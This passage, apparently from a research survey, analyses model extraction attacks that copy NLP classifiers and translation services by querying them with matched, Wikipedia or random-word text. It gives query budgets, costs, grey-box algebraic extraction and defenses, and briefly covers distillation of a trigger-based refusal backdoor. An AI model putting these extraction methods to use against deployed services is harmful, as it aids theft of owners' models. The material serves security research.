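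Across victims, the relationship between overlap and accuracy mostly disappears. AG News has the highest overlap in the table, at 72%, but the copy lost 4 points of accuracy. The Trustpilot victim queried with news had an overlap of only 51%, and its copy lost 1.4 points. Over all eight rows, the correlation between one-word overlap and the copy's accuracy is 0.11. The correlation between overlap and accuracy lost, which allows for differences between victims, is −0.34, but it weakens to −0.13 without the blog victim queried with news.

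One reason is that 1x means about 73 times as many queries for Yelp as for blog posts, which raises recall. Another is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Sorting reviews into positive and negative often depends on common words such as "terrible", which occur in almost any large body of English, while sorting articles or posts into topics depends on a wider vocabulary.

A smaller version of the AG News task shows how much such factors matter. Its victim was trained on 11,657 articles that mention at least one of five people. With news queries at 1x, the copy lost 8.0 points, twice as much as on the full dataset, even though the victim's text and the queries came from the same sources. The smaller number of queries explains only part of the difference, because the copy on the full dataset lost 5.3 points with about as many queries (11,200, at 0.1x).

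*EnSiTa* (2026) covers more domains, though its translation models learned from human translations rather than from a victim's outputs. Each model trained on one kind of text, such as government documents, and was tested on others. For a network without pretraining, the correlation between the divergence of two domains and the translation score was −0.56, so divergence accounted for about 31% of the variation in scores. The effect was less visible in pretrained models. BERT surrogates are also pretrained, so overlap may predict their accuracy less well than it would for a network without pretraining.

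### The blog classifier queried with news

The largest change in either table is in the accuracy of the blog classifier's copy with news queries, which rose from 18% at 0.1x to 33% at 0.5x and 83% at 1x. With reviews, the jump came earlier, from 37% at 0.1x to 85% at 0.5x. He and colleagues point out that the blog dataset is the smallest of the four, so 0.1x is only about 710 queries, shared among ten topics. The other victims received at least three times as many queries at 0.1x.

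Part of the collapse may also come from short training rather than from a lack of information in the queries. Every surrogate made four passes over its data in batches of 64, with one weight update per batch. The blog surrogate therefore received about 48 updates at 0.1x, compared with about 224 at 0.5x and 444 at 1x. Forty-eight may be too few for BERT to learn a ten-way task from any text. An attacker could train longer by making more passes over the same 710 answers, at no extra charge.

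At 0.5x, both surrogates received the same number of updates, but the one trained on reviews was 52 points more accurate, so short training cannot explain the gap. The news articles may have covered the topics poorly. If the victim assigned most of them to a few of its ten topics, the surrogate trained on news would have seen few examples of the rest until the attacker sent more articles. Neither paper gives the distribution of the victim's labels, which would show whether this happened.

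Mismatch does the most harm when queries are scarce. Reviews beat news by 52 points at a budget of 0.5x, but by only 5 points at 1x and 5x, so an experiment at a single budget could make the choice of source look either decisive or minor.

### Translation systems

A translation system returns a whole sentence per query, rather than the single label a classifier returns. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied several such systems from their translations, without any probabilities.

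They scored translations with BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap with a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of n-grams in the system's version that also occur in the human version. The factor b penalises translations that are too short. It is 1 if the system's version is at least as long as the human one, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the human and system versions.

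In one of their examples, the human translation is "other places around the country had similar rooms", and the victim's translation has "in" instead of "around". The victim's translation matches the human one on seven of eight words, five of seven two-word sequences, three of six three-word sequences and two of five four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.595, so the score is 59.5. A good translation can therefore score far below 100. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

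In a simulated attack, Wallace and colleagues trained a victim to translate TED talks from German into English. They copied it using either the same talks or sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. On held-out talks, the victim scored 34.6 and the copy made with the talks scored 34.4. The Europarl copy scored 33.9 and learned more slowly. It also had three times as much training text, so the half-point gap between the copies understates the effect of using mismatched text.

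The Europarl copy also resembled its victim closely, despite the mismatched queries. Wallace and colleagues measured agreement by calculating BLEU again, with the victim's translations in place of the human ones. The copy made with TED talks scored 69.7 and the Europarl copy 67.7. Two networks trained on the same human translations from different random starting weights scored only 62.1 with each other.

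The loss is smaller than for most of the classifiers, although BLEU and accuracy have different scales. One likely reason is that a translated sentence gives the surrogate a target for every word. Another is that talks and parliamentary speeches share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary, so the surrogate can still learn how the victim handles German verbs from a sentence about fishing quotas.

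*Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with no victim model. The experiment fine-tuned language models to translate between English and either Odia or Assamese, two Indian languages, using 1,000 human translations and 40,000 untranslated sentences per language. Only the source of the untranslated sentences varied. Text from the same collection as the test set gave the best results on all five measures. For translation into Odia and Assamese, adding text from any other source still gave better results than using the 1,000 human translations alone.

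#### Commercial systems

Wallace and colleagues next copied three commercial services that translate English into German. They sent the services about 4.5 million sentences from the training set of WMT14, a translation competition. They estimated that an attacker could collect the translations for as little as $10 through the services' free demonstration pages. They tested the copies on news, which they treated as the same domain as the queries, and on TED talks.

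| Service | News: service | News: copy | Talks: service | Talks: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

All three copies trailed their victims by more on talks (0.6 to 0.9 points) than on news (0.2 to 0.5 points). Both tests used the same victims and queries, so this comparison isolates the effect of matching the queries to the test text better than the BERT experiments do. However, the differences are small, and the tests covered only two kinds of text. The copies came within a point of the victims, but nobody outside the companies knew what the services were trained on, so the researchers could not measure how closely the queries resembled that data.

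The result was more striking for Nepali, which has few human translations to or from English. The best public system scored 15.1 on a standard test, compared with 22.1 for Google's. Wallace and colleagues had Google translate about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from a general web crawl, and the copy they trained on the output scored 22.0. Untranslated Nepali text was far easier to find than translations, which Google's system supplied. The Wikipedia queries also suited the test, whose sentences come from Wikipedia.

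### Recent comparisons with generative models

Few studies since 2025 have copied a general-purpose language model several times while varying only the queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under matched conditions, but all six used the same pool of public text. The closest evidence comes from research on distillation, where the teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the surrogate.

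In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 62 sources of questions. For each source, they collected answers to 31,600 questions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and fine-tuned the same smaller model on those answers, repeating questions where a source had too few. For each subject, the table gives the highest score on each kind of test among the three sources with the best overall results.

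| Subject of the questions | Code tests | Maths tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27.5 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| Maths | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Science | 11.9 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

Matching the subject more than doubled the score on code and helped moderately on maths. It made no difference on science, where maths questions worked as well as science questions. Results also varied widely between sources on the same subject. The lowest-ranked maths source led to a score of 38.6 on maths tests, well below the scores from good code questions. Matching the subject is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Because DeepSeek-R1's training data is secret, the experiment varies only how closely the queries match the intended use.

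*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two equally sized sets of maths problems to test the effect of matching the teacher's training data. One set had been used in the teacher's later training, while the other came from a different maths collection, with duplicates removed. The student did better with the problems from the teacher's training. In a separate experiment with another teacher, rewording the instructions around each problem to match that teacher's training format also helped.

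The comparison of problem sets is weak because the set the teacher practised on may contain better problems. Training a second teacher on the other set would have settled this. Using only problems the teacher had practised on also made the student's answers less varied, and the paper suggests mixing in others. The method needs the probability the teacher gives to each token the student writes, which an attacker who receives only text does not have.

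At the other extreme, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used prompts unrelated to the task. They trained a teacher on school science questions until it scored 80.6% on the ARC-Challenge test. They then had it respond to Dolly, a set of general instructions, or generate sequences of numbers, and trained a smaller student on the output. The student's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% with Dolly and to 56.3% with numbers. The same procedure with a teacher that lacked the science training left the student slightly below 50%, so the gain came from that training.

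The students closed less than a quarter of the gap in score with their teacher, and the effect was inconsistent. A Gemma student gained at most 0.3 points on the same test, although its teacher scored more than ten points higher. Mansurov and colleagues did not include students trained on the teacher's answers to science questions, so it is unknown how much the students lost by training on off-task text.

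They also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of such requests, but students trained on their written answers refused at most 3%. This fits the coverage bound, because the queries did not cover inputs with the trigger. Students that learned from the teacher's full token probabilities on Dolly prompts refused up to 85.5%. These probabilities carried information about inputs absent from the student's training data, as soft labels did for the missing 3s in the experiment by Hinton and colleagues.

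### Copies that outperform their victims

The owner of the electronics shop wanted a copy for text unlike the victim's training data. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Student Surpasses Teacher*. Their attacker sends the victim unlabelled text from a new domain and uses the copy in that domain, so the queries resemble the text the copy will be used on but not the victim's training data.

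The sentiment victim was a BERT model trained on long film reviews, and the translation victim was trained on general German and English text. The last column shows how the same kind of network performs when trained on human labels or translations from the new domain.

| Domain of queries and test | Victim | Copy | Trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (accuracy) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 91.5% |
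| Financial sentences (accuracy) | 74.9% | 83.6% | 97.7% |
| Legal texts (BLEU) | 23.3 | 23.8 | 38.5 |
| Koran (BLEU) | 9.8 | 10.0 | 19.5 |

Each copy outperformed its victim. The differences were even larger for commercial services on the financial sentences, where Google's sentiment service was 68.4% accurate and its copy 83.9%, while IBM's was 58.7% accurate and its copy 85.0%. The gains in translation were much smaller, and one copy of a larger victim scored slightly worse than its victim on the Koran (10.30 against 10.33).

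Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to domain adaptation, the adjustment of a model to a new kind of text. They cite an upper bound on the copy's error, equal to the victim's error in its own domain, plus twice the total variation distance between the domains, plus a term for the copy's disagreement with the victim. This bound cannot explain the result because it grows as the domains move apart, whereas the sentiment copies outperformed their victims by the most in the more distant domain. It also exceeds 1 for texts as different as film reviews and financial sentences.

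A simpler explanation is that training can average out a victim's scattered errors, though not its consistent ones. Suppose 100 financial sentences report falling profits, and the victim labels 70 of them negative and 30 positive because of incidental words. A surrogate that treats all 100 alike will learn the majority label and correctly call them all negative. If the victim had instead labelled 70 of them positive, the surrogate would have been wrong on all 100.

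Xu and colleagues did not compare query sources directly by training a surrogate on film reviews and testing it on financial sentences. Such a surrogate would probably have scored about 74.9%, the same as the victim, because a perfect copy would behave exactly like the victim. The extra 8.7 points scored by the surrogate trained with financial queries are therefore probably due to those queries.

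To produce an accurate copy, the queries should therefore resemble the texts the attacker will use the copy on, even when the victim was trained on different text. The victim's training data still matters because it affects how many of the labels are correct. On short film reviews, which are close to the victim's training data, the copy came within 1.4 points of a network trained on human labels, but on financial sentences it was 14.1 points behind.

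The gain in accuracy reduces agreement. Google's service and its copy differ in accuracy by 15.5 points on the financial sentences, so they must disagree on at least 15.5% of them. This makes the copy less useful for reconnaissance.

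## Random words, Wikipedia and the role of pretraining

Krishna and colleagues copied BERT models fairly well by querying them with strings of random words, and better with text from Wikipedia. The random strings resemble neither a victim's training data nor anything its customers would send. These results are the strongest apparent evidence that an attacker can do without similar text.

They attacked four victims, each a BERT-large (the 24-layer version of BERT) fine-tuned for one task:

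- **SST2:** decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- **MNLI:** decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither.
- **SQuAD:** answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage.
- **BoolQ:** answer a yes-or-no question about a passage.

### Building the queries

The researchers built both kinds of query from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. To make a random query for SST2, they picked the length of a sentence in the collection and drew that many words at random from the 10,000 most frequent. One example is "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the victim rated 77% likely to be negative. To make a Wikipedia query, they took a whole sentence and replaced any word outside the 10,000 with a random one from the list. This garbled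 some sentences, such as "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", which the victim rated 99% likely to be positive.

The other three tasks take two texts as input, so they needed extra rules. For MNLI, the hypothesis was a copy of the premise with three words replaced at random. "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come" became "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come", and the victim labeled the pair a contradiction with 99.9% confidence. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the passage was either an intact Wikipedia paragraph or a jumble of words drawn in proportion to their frequency. The question was a typical opening word followed by random words from the passage, with a question mark at the end for SQuAD. A paragraph about Allied troops in the winter of 1915 produced the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", which the SQuAD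 victim answered with "Ottoman forces".

These rules mattered more on MNLI than the choice between random words and Wikipedia. When the researchers paired each Wikipedia sentence with an unrelated one, the copy was only 52.0% accurate, compared with 76.0% when they paired it with a version of itself in which three words were replaced. The victim almost never predicts that a sentence follows from an unrelated one, so the copy had few examples of that answer to learn from. Using Wikipedia sentences instead of random words added only 1.5 points. The attacker therefore knew something about the victim's data, namely that MNLI's paired sentences often share many words.

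### Accuracy, agreement and cost

The table gives the results at 1x, plus one larger attack on BoolQ. The surrogates were also BERT-large and learned from soft labels. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "Ottoman forces" and the model answers "Ottoman forces nearby", two of the model's three words are right (67%) and it has found both correct words (100%). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, 80%.

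| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Random words: accuracy / agreement | Wikipedia: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
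| BoolQ, 50x | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not tried | 72.7% / 84.7% |

Hard labels cost the Wikipedia copies at most 0.8 points of accuracy on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

The sentiment copies came close to their victim, but the BoolQ copy was weaker than its score suggests. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. The victim scored 14.0 points above that, while the 1x copy scored only 4.7 points above it. With 50 times as many queries, the copy's margin rose to 10.6 points.

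The SQuAD result is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. When Krishna and colleagues paired real SQuAD passages with made-up questions, the copy gave exactly the right answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for passages from WikiText. A model trained on the real questions and human answers reached 83.9%. Most of the loss therefore came with the artificial questions, the part of the query least like the victim's data.

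### An exchange rate between queries and real data

Krishna and colleagues also trained models on fractions of the real data, and copied victims trained on all of it using query budgets from 0.1x to 10x the size of the victim's training set. Comparing the two shows how many queries it takes to replace one real example.

The SQuAD copy scored 86.1 when trained on as many Wikipedia queries as there were examples in the real training set. Models trained on 10% and 20% of the real data scored 84.1 and 86.6, so it took between five and ten queries to match the benefit of one real example. On MNLI, it took more than 100. A copy trained on about 3.9 million Wikipedia queries, ten times the size of the real training set, was 79.3% accurate, while a model trained on a tenth of the real data, about 39,000 examples, reached 81.9%.

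| Task | Score with 1x Wikipedia queries | Real data giving that score | Score with 10x Wikipedia queries | Real data giving that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.4% | 0.1x to 0.2x | 91.4% | 0.1x to 0.2x |
| MNLI | 77.8% | under 0.1x | 79.3% | under 0.1x |
| SQuAD (F1) | 86.1 | 0.1x to 0.2x | 89.4 | 0.5x to 1x |
| BoolQ | 66.8% | 0.2x to 0.5x | 70.3% | 0.5x to 1x |

As the query budget grows, one real example becomes equivalent to more queries, because the copied models stop improving. On SST2, using ten times as many queries did not improve the copy, so the number of queries equivalent to one real example rose from 5–10 to 50–100. On MNLI, accuracy peaked at 79.7% with a 5x query budget. From the coverage bound, we would expect such a plateau when the queries leave some inputs uncovered.

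Random words are even less effective. On SQuAD, the copy needed 10x random queries to score 85.8, almost the same as with 1x Wikipedia queries.

The real data had human labels, while the queries had the victim's answers, including its mistakes, so the exchange rate reflects both the text and the labels. The labels probably account for little of it, because a smaller network trained on real SQuAD questions scored 79.6 with human answers and 79.5 with the victim's. An attacker may also accept a poor rate, because 100 MNLI queries cost about ten cents at the estimated prices, which is probably less than a person would charge to write and label one pair of sentences.

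### What the answers to nonsense contain

Krishna and colleagues tested whether a victim's answers to nonsensical questions, which have no correct answer, are arbitrary. They trained five SQuAD victims on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which determines the random parts of training. They measured how closely the five models' answers matched.

| Questions | Average agreement between victims (F1) |
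|---|---|
| SQuAD training questions | 96.9 |
| SQuAD test questions | 90.4 |
| Wikipedia queries | 53.0 |
| Random queries | 41.2 |

The victims' answers to nonsense depended heavily on chance, but the models still agreed far more often than chance alone would explain. Their common behavior must have come from their shared pretraining, task data or network design. A surrogate can learn this behavior from the answers and apply it to real questions.

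The researchers next sorted the queries by how well the five victims agreed on them. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement consistently outperformed copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement queries, especially when the number was small. Krishna and Papernot (2020), in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, take this as a sign that queries work better when they are closer to the victim's training data. But agreement may simply identify cleaner labels, since an answer shared by five models is less likely to reflect an accident of one model's training.

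People did not find the high-agreement queries much like real questions. Three annotators answered a sample of queries on which all five victims had agreed. They matched the victims' answer exactly for 23% of the Wikipedia queries and 22% of the random ones, but got 77% of real SQuAD questions exactly right. They said they had mostly looked for words shared by the question and the passage. If these queries are close to SQuAD, people mostly miss the similarities that BERT detects.

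The copies also agreed with their victim much more on real questions than on the kind of text they had learned from. On fresh Wikipedia queries, the Wikipedia copy's agreement with the victim was 59.2, barely above the 53.0 between independently trained victims. On real questions it was 86.6, not far below the 90.4 between those victims. Testing the copy only on queries like those it learned from would therefore have greatly underestimated its quality. The gap probably arises because a real question and its passage together determine the answer, so two competent models will usually find the same one, whereas a jumbled question has no correct answer for them to agree on.

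Newer work on distillation also suggests that a student model can learn usefully from its teacher's answers to unnatural text. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text used early in a student's pretraining, for example by blending two documents, and trained the student to match its teacher on it. They then continued distillation with ordinary text. The resulting 135-million-parameter student was better than one distilled only on ordinary text with the same total budget, and the extra gain was 1.45 times what distillation adds to normal training. However, this student was trained on both corrupted and ordinary text, while Krishna's attacker had no ordinary text for the task.

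### Copying without pretraining

A BERT surrogate has already learned a great deal about English before the first query. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing BERT with QANet, a reading-comprehension network whose 1.3 million parameters start from random values. In one version, they gave QANet a little information from general text through GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of individual words.

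| Training questions | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia queries | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random queries | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

The scores are F1, and the labels are the victim's answers except in the top BERT figure, which uses human labels. Replacing real questions with Wikipedia queries lowered F1 by 4.5 points for BERT and 20.6 points for QANet with GloVe. QANet could learn the task from real questions, so its small size alone does not explain its larger drop.

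QANet differs from BERT in design as well as pretraining, so a BERT trained from random weights would have been a cleaner comparison. The two QANet columns show the same design with and without GloVe. GloVe raised the score by 12.7 points with random queries, 9.2 with real questions and 4.9 with Wikipedia queries. This limited form of pretraining helped with every kind of query, but the gain did not consistently grow as the queries became less similar to the victim's data.

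Pretraining might help by giving the surrogate general knowledge of language, or by starting it from the same weights as the victim. General knowledge seems to matter more for copying a task. With Wikipedia queries on MNLI, a BERT-large surrogate copied a BERT-base victim more accurately (76.3%) than a BERT-base surrogate did (75.7%). XLNet, a stronger pretrained network, also copied the SQuAD victim better than BERT-large did, scoring 89.2 against 86.1. Sharing a network still helped somewhat, since a BERT-base surrogate scored 75.7% when its victim was also BERT-base but 72.5% when the victim was BERT-large.

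Sharing starting weights matters much more when the queries contain nothing about the behaviour to be copied. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small language models (the teachers) to favour a particular animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and trained other models (the students) on those numbers. Among students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control model did, the median increase in that probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. It fell to 6.0 when they shared only their initial weights and had seen the pretraining data in different orders, and to 0.8 when both the weights and the order differed. These results show that unrelated text can be far more informative when the models have a common origin, though Tang and colleagues found some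 transfer without one. A preference for an animal is much simpler than answering questions, so the figures do not predict how well a task would transfer.

### When the victim shares a frozen encoder

In an extreme case, the attacker already has almost the entire victim. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, considered owners who take a public encoder such as BERT, leave its weights unchanged, and train only a final layer on top. For BERT-base, the embedding e of a text has 768 numbers. For a victim with two classes, the final layer then determines the probabilities through

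ln(p_positive / p_negative) = w · e + b

where w contains 768 weights and b is a constant. The attacker can run the public encoder to get e, and the API supplies the probabilities. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in 769 unknowns. This is the attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on logistic regression, with BERT's embeddings as the input features.

For SST2, 769 queries were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the victim on every test input. With three classes, as in MNLI, each query gives the attacker one equation for each of two log-ratios, so the same number of queries is enough in theory. In practice, rounding errors meant that about twice as many were needed. The only requirement for the texts is that their embeddings are not weighted sums of one another, so their similarity to the victim's data does not matter to the algebra.

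However, few owners would want to sell these victims, which were 75% accurate on SST2 and 43% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of BERT-base, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%, but the public encoder no longer gave the victim's exact embeddings. The algebraic copy's agreement with the victim fell to 83% on SST2 and 44% on MNLI, even with more queries.

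The choice of text mattered again with the fine-tuned SST2 victim. With 1,536 queries, real review sentences produced a copy that agreed with the victim on 81% of other review sentences. Random strings produced a copy that agreed on only 63% of review sentences, although it agreed on 90% of other random strings. The random strings did not fully reveal how fine-tuning had changed the victim.

Raj and Varma (2024) report a related pattern for image classifiers in *Examining the Threat Landscape*. They queried victims with 5,000 general photographs and received hard labels. The surrogate was ViT-L/16, a large vision network pretrained on 14 million images. When they trained only the victims' final layers to recognise ten kinds of object, the surrogate agreed with a victim built on ViT-L/16 on 94.3% of test images. Agreement was only 73.2% with a victim built on ResNet-18, an older and smaller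 network. They attribute the difference to the knowledge that both victim and attacker gain from pretraining.

Accuracy explains much of this gap. The ViT-L/16 victim was 97.6% accurate and its copy 94.5%, so they had to agree on at least 92.1% of the images. The ResNet-18 victim was only 80.7% accurate. When Raj and Varma fine-tuned all the victims' layers, the older networks became accurate too, and the pattern disappeared on this task, with agreement of 93.8% for a ResNet-50 victim and 91.1% for one built on ViT-B/16. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, the newer networks remained easier to copy, with agreement of 54% to 56%, compared with 41% to 49% for the older ones. The study tested only images, so it supports the argument about text only by analogy.

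### A shared vocabulary

Attacks with random inputs have worked much less well on image classifiers than on language models. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to the small vocabulary that different kinds of text share. A film review, an encyclopaedia article and random words drawn from that encyclopaedia all contain many of the same common words, so a classifier responds to them in similar ways. Pixels can take a much wider range of values, and random pixels resemble nothing in a classifier's training data. Krishna and Papernot suggest that an attacker might do better on images by combining random patches of real photographs, which would be closer to shuffling real words.

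Shafran and colleagues supported this explanation by generating MNLI queries letter by letter instead of word by word. These queries rarely contained real words, and they helped the attacker much less than random sequences of real words did. Krishna and colleagues found that the choice of real words had a smaller effect. Their copy was 78.1% accurate when the premises were made from MNLI's own words and 74.6% accurate when the words came from the whole WikiText vocabulary. Using only WikiText's 10,000 most frequent words closed about half of this gap.

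Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, changed the vocabulary more drastically. Their MNLI victim, which returned hard labels, was a RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with stronger pretraining. A surrogate of the same kind, trained on random words from WikiText, reached 84.3% accuracy against the victim's 90.6%, a smaller drop than Krishna and colleagues measured for BERT. Another surrogate, pretrained on about 100 languages, reached 78.6%. When the researchers drew the words from papers about COVID-19, where "RNA" and "respiratory" are common, that surrogate's accuracy fell to chance.

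Keskar and colleagues conclude that the attack is unlikely to work when the queries come from a different domain. This conclusion is too broad, since Wikipedia is a different domain from film reviews and still worked on SST2. They also do not report which labels the victim returned. If the victim gave nearly every COVID-19 query the same label, as BERT almost did for some of the badly paired sentences, the surrogate would have had almost nothing to learn, however familiar the words were.

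They also compared embeddings and found that random queries were, on average, about as close to MNLI's training examples as real test examples were. They suggest that pretrained models may be poor at distinguishing gibberish from real input. However, a detector that Krishna and colleagues trained on a victim's internal signals separated real MNLI inputs from Wikipedia queries with 99.3% accuracy, so closeness on average does not make queries indistinguishable from real inputs.

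The multilingual surrogate gives the clearest evidence that pretraining can substitute for similar text. It learned the task entirely from an English victim's answers to random English words. On human translations of the test questions, it was 71.5% accurate in French, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.3% in Urdu, compared with 77.0% in English. The random English text shares almost no words with Chinese sentences, so their similarity measured by word overlap would be near zero. The surrogate could still apply what it had learned because its pretraining had connected the two languages.

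Pretraining therefore partly makes up for differences between the queries and the text on which the attacker uses the copy. It cannot supply the victim's answers, so the attacker still needs queries that the victim answers much as it would answer text from its own task. Common English words, arranged by rules that imitate the task, often drew such answers, but words from the COVID-19 papers apparently did not.

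## How much the attacker must already know about the victim's data

Papers on model extraction commonly claim or assume that an attacker avoids the owner's costs of collecting suitable inputs and labelling them. Shafran and colleagues argue that attackers often avoid only the labelling cost, because current attacks tacitly rely on inputs drawn from the victim's own data distribution. An attacker who has such inputs needs the victim only for labels, which paid annotators could provide instead.

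Suppose an attacker has 22,000 unlabelled Trustpilot reviews. They could get labels by sending the reviews to the victim's classifier or by paying people to read them, so the attack is worthwhile only if the API is cheaper. An attacker who has only Wikipedia sentences can't use human labellers, because people can't sensibly rate a sentence about a bridge as a customer review. Anything the surrogate learns about the task therefore has to come from the victim.

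### Fixing the number of queries and varying the mix

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by three things: its in-distribution data, its other data, and its policy for choosing queries from both. Published attacks often differ in several of these ways at once. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction describe attacks that can be compared with one another.

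Shafran and colleagues fix the total number of queries and vary the share that is in-distribution, so the number of queries can't explain a difference between the copied models. With 100,000 queries, for example, one attacker might send 10,000 in-distribution texts and 90,000 others, while another sends 50,000 of each.

On MNLI, the victim was 83.64% accurate. An attacker with 10% of the victim's training inputs, or about 39,000 sentence pairs, made a copy that was 77.85% accurate. With 50% of the inputs, accuracy rose to 81.94%. Guessing gives about 33%, so the copy made with 10% of the inputs recovered nearly nine-tenths of the victim's advantage over guessing. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that a tenth of MNLI's real data was more useful than millions of Wikipedia queries.

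Outside data helped less as the attacker's share of in-distribution data grew. This is partly because the copy trailed its victim by only 1.7 points at a 50% share, which left little room for further data from any source to improve it. The shrinking benefit therefore doesn't prove that outside text contains little information, but it does mean that an attacker with plenty of in-distribution text has little reason to look for more elsewhere.

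Shafran and colleagues also compared surrogates trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels and the dataset's true labels. The three surrogates were nearly equally accurate, as expected from the labelling-oracle argument. However, the attacker in these experiments used the victim's own training inputs. A network usually gives the correct label for an example it was trained on, so the victim's hard labels would have been almost the same as the true ones. On fresh text from the same source, the victim would make more mistakes, and the true labels might have a clearer advantage.

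### The same question for images

Shafran and colleagues also ran their comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) show how large the effect of the data can be on the same dataset. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.6% accurate and returned only hard labels. Their copy was a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They queried the victim with its own training images, with images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, or with pictures from an image generator. The table gives the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images when they picked the queries at random.

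| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The attacker needed 45,000 CINIC-10 images to make as good a copy as 5,000 CIFAR-10 images did, and 45,000 generated images produced a worse copy than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The most accurate copy outperformed its victim, probably because the copy had been pretrained and the victim had not.

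The study also tested the third part of Shafran and colleagues' description, the selection policy. With 10,000 generated pictures, a method that favoured inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary raised accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5%. Using 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images instead raised it to 92.0%. The gain from in-distribution data was almost four times the gain from better selection, which supports Shafran and colleagues' claim that such data outweighs the choice of policy.

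In-distribution data helped much less with copying the victim's mistakes than with copying its correct answers. A surrogate with the same design as the victim and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images reproduced 98.4% of the victim's correct answers on test images but only 21.1% of its incorrect ones. This is probably because the victim makes few errors on its own training images, so the surrogate can learn little from those labels about where the victim goes wrong. The low match on errors matters to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants to copy the victim's mistakes.

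### A victim that gives unrelated answers outside its task

Out-of-distribution queries can work because an ordinary victim often processes unfamiliar inputs much as it does familiar ones. The linear classifier's boundary, for example, continues unchanged beyond the task region. To test how much attacks depend on this, Shafran and colleagues built an instrumented victim that behaves differently when its confidence is low. It handles a query as follows.

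1. The victim computes its usual probabilities for the input.
2. It compares the highest probability with a threshold.
3. If the probability is above the threshold, it returns its normal answer.
4. If the probability is below the threshold, it returns an answer unrelated to the way it performs its task.

Most in-distribution queries produce confident predictions, so an attacker who sends them still receives useful labels. An attacker who sends mainly unfamiliar inputs receives many unrelated answers, and a surrogate trained on those answers learns behaviour that is useless for the task.

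The instrumented victim affected attacks less when they used Wikipedia or nonsense text. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that their victims answered some nonsensical sentences with near certainty. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a text resembles the victim's data, and a confidence threshold would still return the normal answer to such sentences.

The change also makes the victim less accurate for legitimate customers, because some genuine inputs fall below the threshold. Suppose 8% of genuine inputs do, and the original victim would have answered 60% of these correctly. If the unrelated answers are right a third of the time, as guesses on a three-way task would be, the victim's accuracy falls by 8% × (60% − 33%), or about two percentage points.

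The instrumented victim is a useful experiment because it removes information that ordinary victims reveal. An attack that fails against it probably depends on the victim's behaviour outside its task, but could still succeed against an ordinary victim.

### How often random text is useful

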